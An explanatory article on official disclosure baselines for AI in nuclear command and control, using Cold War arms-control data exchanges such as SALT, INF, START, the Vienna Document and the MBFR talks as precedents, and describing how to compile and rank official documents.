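# Official disclosure baselines for military AI and nuclear risk dialogue among states

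## What a disclosure baseline is, and why AI in nuclear forces calls for one

A disclosure baseline is a dated, sourced record of what states have officially disclosed on a military subject, against which anyone can compare their later statements and conduct. The baselines discussed here cover artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces of nuclear-armed states, particularly in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and transmit the order to respond. No treaty defines the term or obliges a government to keep such a record. A foreign ministry might compile one before talks, two governments might compile one together, or a research institute might compile one on its own from public documents.

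The closest diplomatic term to "disclosure baseline" is transparency. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, define transparency as a spectrum of information-sharing activities that differ in depth, formality and how much dialogue they allow. (The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.) A government practises transparency when it publishes a warhead total, and also when it gives a rival confidential data under a treaty and lets inspectors check them. A disclosure baseline collects the documents that such acts produce. Hartwell and Spilman call numbers and declarations "necessary baseline information" but add that these give little insight into the motives behind a policy.

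### What goes into the record

A disclosure baseline draws on three kinds of official information. Official statements include declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use its weapons. Doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces should plan and fight. System information covers what function equipment and software serve, where the forces use them, how they are tested and who approves them. Statements are the easiest to find and the easiest for a government to make. Doctrine is written for a state's own officers, so it is better evidence of what they will do, though much of it is secret. System information would answer the most questions about AI, but governments publish the least of it.

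Declared policy differs from posture, meaning what forces stand ready to do from day to day, and from capability, meaning what their equipment could do if ordered. China shows why a compiler has to keep them apart. Its declared policy is that it will never use nuclear weapons first. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that American officials, citing China's new missile silos, have claimed it may be moving towards launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack and before the warheads land. A retired colonel of China's missile force has written that China can already retaliate that fast. The policy and the posture could both be real, since a state that fires on warning still believes it is firing second. But the no-first-use pledge is an official statement, the claim about launch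 on warning is a rival's inference, and the colonel's remark is neither. A record that files all three under "Chinese policy" would mislead a negotiator.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in the United States alone. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. When considering AI, it is easier to follow events in order, from the first sensor to the launch, much as John Harvey did in a 2019 account of the American system. The example here is American because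 the United States has published the most.

Since the Cold War, nuclear forces have used rule-based programs, which apply instructions written by people. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, distinguishes these from machine learning, in which a program learns correlations from data and its makers often cannot explain a given output. A government that admits to "AI" in its command system may mean either kind of program.

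Warning starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that then track the missile in flight. Software already raises an alert automatically when the data cross a preset threshold, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Machine learning could find patterns in the sensor data sooner, or find signs of launch preparations in satellite images.

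Attack assessment is the judgement of whether a warning is real. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, makes this judgement using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. AI could merge the sources faster and filter out false alarms. It could also report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is, and Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide good training data. If one model combines both streams before an officer sees either, a single flaw in that model can also defeat the purpose of requiring two sources, which is to prevent one fault from causing a wrong assessment.

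Planning happens mostly in peacetime. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, selects targets with the regional commands, and planners then match weapons to those targets. Older software worked from fixed flight profiles, but Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect AI tools to generate and re-rank strike options continuously as intelligence comes in.

An emergency conference links senior advisers with the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. Decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes options for a human decision-maker, already present options and their likely consequences under time pressure. A more capable system could recommend one of those options. The known danger is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, which gets worse when people have only minutes to act.

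Once the president has decided, the order travels as an authenticated emergency action message. Software can already compose these messages quickly after a human decision, and AI might route them around jammed or destroyed links. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers then carry out the order. AI could improve guidance or, more drastically, replace the crews. The usual example of a crewless system is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone. The US Air Force has indicated that its new B-21 bomber will carry nuclear weapons only with a human flying it.

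People who follow the American programme closely disagree about how much AI is already being integrated into NC3. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner judged in July 2025 that the integration of cutting-edge AI was very likely under way. Two months later Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the founding head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. Neither position is well supported. The first relies partly on work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear laboratories, which concerns research and risk evaluation, and on a naval data link whose manufacturer does not mention AI. The second is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress, which called AI "central" to NC3 modernisation. If specialists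 cannot settle this for the most open nuclear power, a rival's intelligence service will also have trouble, and it will have more reason to assume the worst.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually respond to worries about AI by describing human control in terms of a "loop". A system with a human in the loop cannot take a given action unless a person authorises it. A system with a human on the loop can act by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A system with the human out of the loop acts with nobody in a position to intervene.

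The words "a given action" matter because one command system can contain all three arrangements. Warning software may raise an alert without human approval, officers may supervise the tracking that follows, and a president must still authorise a launch. Readers therefore learn little from a pledge to keep a human in the loop unless they know which action it covers. According to *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (Kahn 2022), the Soviet Perimeter system, or "dead hand", passed launch authority to junior officers if contact with the leadership failed. Those officers still had to choose whether to launch, so the system was not fully automatic, although people often describe it that way.

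Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee a real check. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was an error. He was right, and he was free to doubt the system. An officer who sees only the conclusion of a model he cannot question, and has little time to decide, would meet the definition of "in the loop" but might provide no real check. Some American specialists dislike the phrase for a different reason, which is that people cannot steer most munitions continuously from launch to impact. For conventional weapons, they prefer to speak of human judgement over the use of force.

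### How ignorance could mislead a government

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a naval crisis. A has recently given its intelligence staff software that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers, and has said publicly only that a human will always decide on nuclear use. B's officers notice that A now reacts within minutes to movements it used to miss for a day. A may have better image analysis, or it may have connected automated warning to its nuclear alert procedures. B has no document that would help it tell which explanation is right, so its planners prepare for the worse case and disperse their launchers, which A's software then flags as preparation for an attack.

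This scenario involves no malfunction or deception. If A had stated earlier that the software served analysts and that its output reached no nuclear alert system without human review, B's officers would have had, though not proof, a less alarming explanation to weigh and a precise question to ask over the hotline.

The misreading can happen even if A does not have the software. Shanahan warns that the mere perception of AI in a rival's command system could be destabilising. Over time, the same uncertainty feeds a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. Saltini expects that a state which believes its rival has gained an advantage from AI may copy it, build something to blind it, or rewrite its own doctrine.

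### Confidence-building, arms control and the uses of a baseline

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step, such as an information exchange or notification, meant to reduce misperception between rivals without changing their forces. Arms control in the stricter sense limits what states may have and provides ways to check that they comply. For example, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, combined ceilings with data exchanges and on-site inspections.

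In 2022, Kahn proposed one for AI, a joint declaration by the five NPT nuclear powers that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. She conceded that a treaty would be better but argued that tense relations made one unlikely and that rigid rules written early might fit the technology badly later. She added that states would give up nothing by making the pledge, because human confirmation of a launch had been standard practice for decades. That makes the pledge easier to sign but also makes a signature less informative. Hartwell and Spilman identify another weakness of voluntary disclosure: a government can stop or reverse it at will, and outsiders often cannot verify it.

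A disclosure baseline places no limits on states, and it becomes a confidence-building measure only when governments exchange or acknowledge it. It would first help later talks by settling definitions. According to Su and colleagues, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in China refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure from sensors to force management. China and the United States could therefore both promise in good faith to keep AI out of NC3 and mean different things. The glossary of nuclear terms that China submitted on behalf of the P5 in 2015 is a precedent for settling definitions in writing.

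A disclosure baseline would also give negotiators a starting point they need not renegotiate, because it contains only what governments have already cleared for release. India, for instance, announced in 2003 that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, so a delegation asking where software advises Indian leaders would not need to ask who those leaders are.

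Gaps in official disclosure show only when someone compares the national records. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not yet taken a clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. Such a gap is worth asking about, though it may mean that there is no programme, that there is a secret one, or that no ministry has thought about it.

Finally, a baseline makes change visible. The United States declared 5,113 warheads as of September 2009 and 3,750 as of September 2020, and because both figures are dated, anyone can calculate that the stockpile fell by about 27 per cent. Changes in AI policy language cannot be calculated this way, but a reader still needs both dated texts to notice that a pledge has narrowed, for example from covering every step leading to a nuclear decision to covering only the decision itself.

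All of this assumes that what governments publish reflects what they do, and it may not. Saltini observes that even if all five NPT nuclear powers promised to leave the final say to humans, there would be no simple way to verify it. Satellites can photograph a silo but not what a program does with sensor data. Shanahan points to the intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapon systems that feed into nuclear systems without being part of them, and thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. A government could therefore sincerely but wrongly declare that its nuclear command uses no AI. An entry in a baseline establishes that a government made a claim on a certain date, but other evidence is needed to show whether the claim is true.

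### The position in late 2026

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a year in which older arms control and non-proliferation agreements weakened further. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome. States have made pledges of human control, including a joint one by the American and Chinese presidents in November 2024, but *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) finds no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. Those states also have not agreed on what "human control" or "in the loop" means, or which steps toward a launch the terms cover.

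## How recorded data and statements were used in earlier arms talks

American and Soviet negotiators also started without shared definitions, and for most of the 1970s they had no shared figures either. Over the following two decades they built several records of the kind an AI baseline would imitate, and some of these helped the talks. In one long negotiation over troops in Central Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact never agreed on a record.

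### SALT: negotiating on American numbers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet negotiator, counts two 1972 agreements as their first result: the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze offensive missiles for five years. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) but did not state how many silos either side had. Neither government would admit inspectors, so each relied on its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. Satellite images were enough to count silos but showed little of what was inside them. The Soviet delegation refused to define precisely what made a missile "heavy", which left room to put larger missiles into existing silos.

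Savranskaya and Welch (1994), in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, transcribed a conference at which veterans of both governments discussed the SALT II talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, said the Soviet side had never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear arms. He said it waited for the Americans to offer one, then accepted it or quibbled with it, and that even the names of the weapons were American.

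Soviet diplomats knew little about their own country's nuclear planning, so they were withholding less than the Americans may have supposed. According to Dobrynin, the General Staff discussed how nuclear weapons might be used but the Foreign Ministry did not, so he and his colleagues learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. He never heard what Soviet military doctrine was, beyond the assurance that it was defensive. When American negotiators raised first strikes or nuclear options, he had trouble telling Moscow whether they were serious. The Soviet side fell back on comparing totals and insisting on equality. A similar problem is likely in talks on nuclear AI, since a foreign ministry may not know what software its country's missile forces use.

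The lack of a record on doctrine also did some damage. According to a document from the National Security Archive (1973), when the American delegation asked about launch on warning, General Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, complained privately to his American counterpart, General Allison, that a military man should know the answer. When Allison said that he did not, Ogarkov replied that Soviet forces had been applying training doctrine from American manuals. The American delegation began to suspect that the Soviets believed the United States planned to launch on warning. That would have explained why Soviet negotiators discounted American worries about the vulnerability of silo-based missiles, since missiles launched on warning would leave their silos before an attack arrived. The suspicion may have been wrong, but years into the talks, neither delegation had a text that could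 have settled the question of the other side's policy.

Dobrynin thought that many issues could have been solved "on the spot" if both sides had made clear from the start that neither intended to strike first. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, was less sure. He had worried more about Soviet leaders misjudging the balance during a war scare in Europe than about a surprise attack, and a declaration of peaceful intent would not have removed that worry. Another participant thought that some Americans would have called a Soviet statement on deterrence a lie, but that it would at least have given the two sides something to discuss. This more modest view seems the best supported of the three.

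The Soviet delegation handed over figures on its country's weapons before the second SALT treaty was signed. American negotiators recalled that its leader, Vladimir Semenov, remarked as he did so that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The result was the data memorandum of 18 June 1979, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces. In a joint text, both delegations agreed on how many weapons of each type had existed on 1 November 1978. Each delegation chief then signed a separate declaration of his own country's holdings on the day of signature. Dobrynin's claim that the Soviet side never mentioned a figure is therefore an exaggeration, as he admitted at the conference, though it fits the earlier years.

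| | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| – for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| – for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
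| – equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,504 |

The totals in the last row, which are simple sums, hardly changed in seven months. Over that period, the Soviet Union added 32 launchers for ICBMs with multiple warheads, while its total number of ICBM launchers stayed at 1,398. It was evidently replacing older missiles with more capable ones.

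Each side could also use the figures to calculate how many launchers and bombers a limit would require it to remove. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, set a ceiling of 2,400 on entry into force, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. On the declared figures, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 104 to meet the first ceiling and 254 in total to meet the second. The United States was already under 2,400 and would have had to remove only 33 to reach 2,250.

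Some disagreements did not fit into the table. The United States worried that the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach its territory, while the Soviet Union denied that it was a heavy bomber. The negotiators left it out of the count. Instead, President Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement about the aircraft and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of those commitments. This put the aircraft on record even though the two sides had not agreed on how to classify it.

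The memorandum also did not give the missiles' size. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, written by a critic of the treaty, objected that the two sides had agreed on a dividing line between light and heavy missiles without agreeing on the weight of the SS-19, the Soviet missile that had caused the argument. The criticism was fair, because the dividing line could settle a dispute only if the two sides also had the data needed to apply it.

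The two governments planned to keep the data current through the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body of diplomats, officers and intelligence specialists. According to *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article defending the process, the commission had met twice a year since 1972 to resolve compliance questions and interpret ambiguous provisions. But Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force, so the data update that both sides had promised to make when it did was never due.

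### INF and START: inspecting the declared figures

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, calls it the first treaty with a full and detailed exchange of data and reliable verification of destruction. Each side sent officers to the other's bases to check the figures, whereas under SALT it had relied on satellites.

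In the memorandum attached to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union declared the number and locations of its SS-20s, the mobile missiles that had done most to start the negotiation. It listed 650 as of 1 November 1987, with 405 deployed and 245 in storage or elsewhere. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and each side then had 30 days to bring its data up to that date. During July and August, American inspectors compared what they found at the declared Soviet sites with the updated lists, while Soviet inspectors did the same at American sites. The two sides then updated their data every six months as the missiles were destroyed. The Soviet Union eliminated its last SS-20s in May 1991, for a total of 654 eliminated.

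That is four more than the first declaration, a small difference that nobody could have noticed or asked about without an itemised and dated list. Inspectors checked whether the declared sites held what the Soviet Union said they held, but they could not rule out missiles hidden at undeclared sites. For that, each side still depended on its own intelligence.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, applied the same sequence to long-range weapons and added a great deal of detail. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* counts 16 types of inspection, 152 types of notification, and a complete data exchange every six months. In a side agreement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments also committed to showing each other their weapons before the baseline inspections started, so that inspectors could recognize each type of missile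 they had to count.

Declared figures were not always exact counts. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT reports that in January 1997 Russia's land-based missile force had 762 missile systems and, according to official data, 3,700 warheads. The counting rules counted every heavy missile as carrying ten warheads, though some carried only one. The negotiators had accepted a figure they knew to be inexact because both sides could apply the rule without opening every missile.

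New START, which followed in 2010, kept the six-monthly exchange and allowed inspectors to check the number of warheads on an individual missile. The PIR Center (2021), a Russian research organisation, reconstructed the negotiations from leaked American diplomatic cables. It treats the length of the treaty's protocol as a sign of how much effort the negotiations took.

The exchange broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped supplying data. The United States withheld its own six-monthly data in March and ended most of its notifications in June. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's claim by the treaty's methods. Russia's last declaration reported 1,549 deployed warheads as of 1 September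 2022, one below the ceiling of 1,550. That figure was more than three years old when the treaty expired in February 2026. Analysts can still start from it, but their estimates involve more guesswork each year.

### Helsinki and Vienna: giving notice of what forces are doing

Missile treaties record what states own, while a separate tradition of European agreements covers what their forces are about to do. This matters because a routine movement can look like preparation for an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The measure was voluntary, and nobody could inspect an exercise to check the notice.

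Moscow long regarded greater openness as a trap. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes a Soviet military journal that called Western proposals for transparency "legitimized espionage" and said they would help NATO aim its missiles. SIPRI did not think the fear absurd, because the same data can be used to check compliance and to choose targets. Yet in September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to give 42 days' notice of military activities involving at least 13,000 troops and to accept inspections on its own soil that it had no right to refuse. The Soviet leadership had changed in the meantime, though inspection technology had not changed much.

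The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, added a yearly exchange of information among the states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The exchange covers the organisation, manpower and major equipment of each state's forces, and their budgets and plans. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such measures also help others detect behaviour that does not match what a state has announced.

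Compliance with the Vienna Document weakened as relations between Russia and the West worsened. States had to invite observers only to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, but Western governments believed the true number was several times higher. Russia also often held snap exercises, for which the document did not require advance notice. In February 2022, Ukraine used a procedure in the document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia gave no explanation, stayed away from the meeting Ukraine then requested, and invaded later that month. From 2023, Russia also stopped taking part in the yearly exchange of military information.

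The Vienna Document was designed to reduce misperception, and Russia was not acting on a misperception that an exchange of data could have corrected, so the war in Ukraine does not by itself show that the document failed. The procedure put Russia's refusal on record, although Western governments had already seen the build-up in satellite images. The numerical thresholds were a more avoidable weakness. A state that must report anything above a certain size has a reason to declare a figure just below it, and an AI agreement that covered only systems above some level of computing power or autonomy would create the same incentive.

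### MBFR: an argument over who had how many soldiers

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) are a warning against putting a baseline first. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 to negotiate cuts in their troops in Central Europe. For most of that time, NATO insisted that before signing anything, the two sides agree on how many troops were there, but they never agreed on a number.

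In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared 805,000 ground troops in the area, about 157,000 fewer than NATO's estimate of about 962,000. NATO put its own ground forces at 791,000. The discrepancy mattered because NATO had proposed a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. Under that ceiling, NATO would have had to withdraw 91,000 soldiers. The Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 by its own count, but 262,000 by NATO's. For the Pact, accepting NATO's estimate would have meant accepting cuts almost three times the size of NATO's before any bargaining over the cuts had begun.

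The Western figures also depended on estimates and on rules that NATO chose. In 1974 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency raised their joint estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 6 per cent, from 8,600 to 9,100, and promised a new estimate every quarter (CIA 1974). In the CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983*, American analysts counted all uniformed servicemen on active duty except naval personnel. They wrote that the United States "currently defines" these servicemen as subject to the negotiation. That rule includes troops who guard railways or build roads, so an alliance that considers them labourers in uniform will reach a smaller number even if it conceals no one.

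NATO also restricted access to its own data. The cover page of a NATO working paper (1975) shows that the alliance classified its data on Warsaw Pact ground forces as secret and put its data on NATO ground forces in a separate part with a higher classification. The Warsaw Pact was more secretive, however. In October 1988 a British defence minister, Archie Hamilton, told Parliament that the Pact was still failing to publish "proper data" and that Britain had to use internal estimates (Hansard, *Warsaw pact central front forces*). The Pact had tabled totals by then, but NATO wanted a breakdown by unit that would show where the gap came from.

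SIPRI's account of the wider negotiations gives reasons to think that the dispute in the MBFR talks went deeper than the demand for agreed data. American governments held that a promise to disarm meant little until they knew how to check it, while Soviet governments held that checking before a disarmament agreement amounted to spying. In 1961 the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin said he would accept strict control over disarmament, but not over the arms that remained. His objection applies closely to MBFR, because a troop baseline mostly describes forces that will remain. SIPRI also warns against taking either side's position at face value. President Nixon told his SALT delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on multiple warheads, a condition that the chief American negotiator believed Moscow was almost certain to refuse.

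In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand for prior agreement on data. It proposed small initial withdrawals of American and Soviet troops and asked for about 30 inspections a year so that it could work out troop numbers afterwards. The talks still made no progress, because the Warsaw Pact would not accept that much inspection. This suggests that the data demand had not been the real obstacle.

The other event came in January 1989, when the Warsaw Pact published its own figures for both alliances, this time for the whole area from the Atlantic to the Urals. The new count matched neither NATO's nor that of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. The table gives the tank figures, from Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

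| Who counted | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks | Pact tanks per NATO tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 51,500 | 16,424 | 3.1 |
| IISS, 1988–89 | 53,000 | 22,200 | 2.4 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 59,470 | 30,690 | 1.9 |

Surprisingly, the Pact declared more tanks of its own than NATO had attributed to it. The dispute was now mainly about the number of NATO's tanks, and some of it came from counting rules, such as whether to include equipment in storage. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, rejected the Pact's claim of rough parity but said that NATO had asked for this data for years and could now negotiate with a better understanding of how each side saw the balance. American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* called the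 figures "in the right ballpark" and expected them to help the talks.

Air & Space Forces Magazine nevertheless considered the discrepancy a major obstacle that negotiators would have to remove before they could discuss cuts. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, disagreed. In the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, he argued that long discussions about how to count could clog the talks and that figures "should not become an obstacle to politics". The outcome supported his view. The new negotiations opened in March 1989, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited each of them to 20,000 tanks. They exchanged detailed data at signing and inspected the declared forces afterwards. Because inspectors could count the remaining forces, the two sides did not have to settle who had been right in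 1988.

The insistence on a baseline therefore seems to have been more a symptom than a cause of the deadlock in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks. By 1989 the Soviet Union had announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops and wanted an agreement, and the troop figures appeared within weeks. One cannot rule out that a more flexible Western position in the 1970s would have produced a modest deal. But the demand certainly let both sides spend years on a respectable technical argument without having to say whether they wanted to withdraw any troops. A government wishing to avoid talks about nuclear AI could use a demand for full prior disclosure in the same way.

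### Applying the precedents to AI

Much of the record-keeping from earlier arms talks would carry over to AI. Delegations can agree on terms, date every entry, place two national declarations side by side when they cannot agree on a joint text, and record a disputed item separately, as Carter and Brezhnev did with the Backfire bomber. They can also exchange information on doctrine, which the SALT delegations mostly failed to do. Miotto points to an encouraging precedent in cybersecurity, where the weapons are also programs. Between 2013 and 2016, the OSCE states adopted sixteen voluntary measures, including exchanges of information on cyber doctrines and strategies, even though their members included Russia and the United States.

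AI systems are harder to count than missiles. An SS-20 took months to build, could be in only one place at a time, and could not be restored once a crew had destroyed it in front of inspectors. Engineers can copy a program to a thousand computers at almost no cost. They can also delete it before an inspection and restore it afterwards, or update it to change what it does without changing how the machine looks. Even an honest government would struggle to count its AI systems, because one model may serve dozens of functions and one function may use several models.

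Missile negotiators faced a milder version of this problem, since they could not see how many warheads a missile carried. They solved it in SALT II by counting launchers by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as carrying them. A similar rule for AI could count every warning centre of a given type as using machine learning once a state had installed it in one of them. Inspectors would not need to read any code. But the missile rule worked because the other side could observe flight tests from its radars and ships. Software tests can't be observed this way, so the AI rule would depend on the word of the state it was meant to constrain.

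Miotto suggests working around the difficulty by asking for information about the hardware that carries the software, rather than the software itself. If a state stations a drone with autonomous navigation near a border, its neighbours care more about why it is there, and whether it signals a change in posture, than about how well it navigates. This approach is sensible for drones, tanks and aircraft, which the Vienna Document already covers or could be made to cover. However, Miotto's study expressly excludes NC3. A model that sorts warning data may run on computers in a decades-old bunker, and installing it need not change the building or the equipment list, so a declaration about hardware would not reveal it. For NC3, there is little alternative to asking governments what their software does and which decisions it feeds into.

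The United States and China are only beginning such a conversation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places their recent plans for dialogue in the tradition of Cold War confidence-building, because the plans contain no limits and no means of verification or enforcement. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting. The American readout announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents involving it. The Chinese readout referred to continuing a dialogue on "AI". Before asking each other for information about systems, the delegations could usefully check whether the two terms cover the same things.

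## Collecting official documents on military AI doctrine and systems

To find out whether "Super Intelligence" and "AI" mean the same thing, a delegation has to gather what each government has already published under those names. Most of this work is clerical, and the usual mistakes are filing a translation as the original, a draft bill as a law, or a leaked memo as policy.

### The order of work

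The compiler first sets the scope, because governments disagree about what counts as military AI. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises five regional consultations facilitated by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2025, where delegates had different ideas of what the "military domain" was. Some Latin American armed forces have mainly non-combat duties, such as building airports, and some delegates asked whether a headquarters that uses commercial cloud services or office software is using military AI. A baseline about nuclear risk can avoid most of this disagreement by defining its scope by function. It covers any official text about software that helps to detect or assess an attack, plan a strike, advise a leader or transmit an order, as well as armed forces' general rules for approving AI. The scope note should also name the states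 covered and give a cutoff date.

Next, the compiler ranks the documents by authority, meaning how firmly each one binds officials and how hard it would be for a government to drop it.

| Type of document | Whom it binds | What it takes to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statute | The executive, including the armed forces | A vote of the legislature |
| 2. Directive | Everyone under the minister who issued it | A new signature |
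| 3. Strategy or posture review | Nobody directly, though it guides plans and budgets | A new edition, often after a change of government |
| 4. National report | Nobody, but it puts a position before other states | A later report that differs |
| 5. Joint statement | Its signatories, politically | One signatory's decision to stop repeating it |
| 6. Readout | Nobody, since one side wrote it alone | Nothing |
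| 7. Speech or interview | Nobody, and perhaps not even the speaker's own ministry | A correction from a spokesman |

The ranking determines which document to follow when two from the same country conflict. A high-ranking document is not necessarily informative, and an interview with a missile commander can contain more information about a system than any statute. The ranking should not be used to compare documents from different countries. China's most authoritative public texts on defence policy are State Council white papers, and it would be a mistake to rank them lower because the United States legislates more.

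Several kinds of document don't fit any one row of the table. A presidential memorandum ranks between a statute and a directive, since it can order a department to rewrite a directive. Prepared testimony usually goes through official clearance, so it ranks with national reports, while an unprepared answer in the same hearing ranks with speeches. A budget request shows only what a ministry wants until the legislature approves the money. Auditors work for the state but not for the ministry they examine, and they are often the best source on old equipment.

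A document's legal rank affects how easily it can be revoked. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". This removed a companion framework that listed forbidden uses of AI, one of which concerned nuclear weapons. Congress had separately put a statement of policy on human action in nuclear decisions into the defence act for fiscal 2025, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal.

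The compiler should keep each text in its original language, with any translation beside it. Chinese military writers use the word *zhinenghua* for the kind of warfare they expect to follow today's networked operations. English translations use "intelligentised" or "intelligent", and a reader can't tell from either word whether the writer means machine learning. An entry may also need more than one date. For example, Russia's defence ministry approved its concept for AI in weapons in 2022, and Russia circulated the text to other governments in Geneva in 2023.

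Superseded versions of a document are worth collecting as carefully as current ones. When the Pentagon reissued its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that "shall", which signals a legal obligation, had become "will". An unnamed Pentagon official said at a briefing that the department had not intended the change. That may well be true, but nobody could have asked about it without the 2012 text.

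Official copies can also become harder to find and use over time. The Department of Defense's press release *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* is now in a "historical collection" on war.gov, under a warning that its links may not work. Because the department has changed its name, a search for "Department of War" will miss most of what it published before 2025. Independent archives help, but their copies can be incomplete. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is an unofficial plain-text copy that may omit footnotes, tables and similar material, which could include the official version's flow chart for working out which weapons need senior approval. It is safest to save the official file on the day one reads it.

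When a search finds no official statement, the entry should say so without interpreting the absence, and should list the places searched, the languages used and the date of the search.

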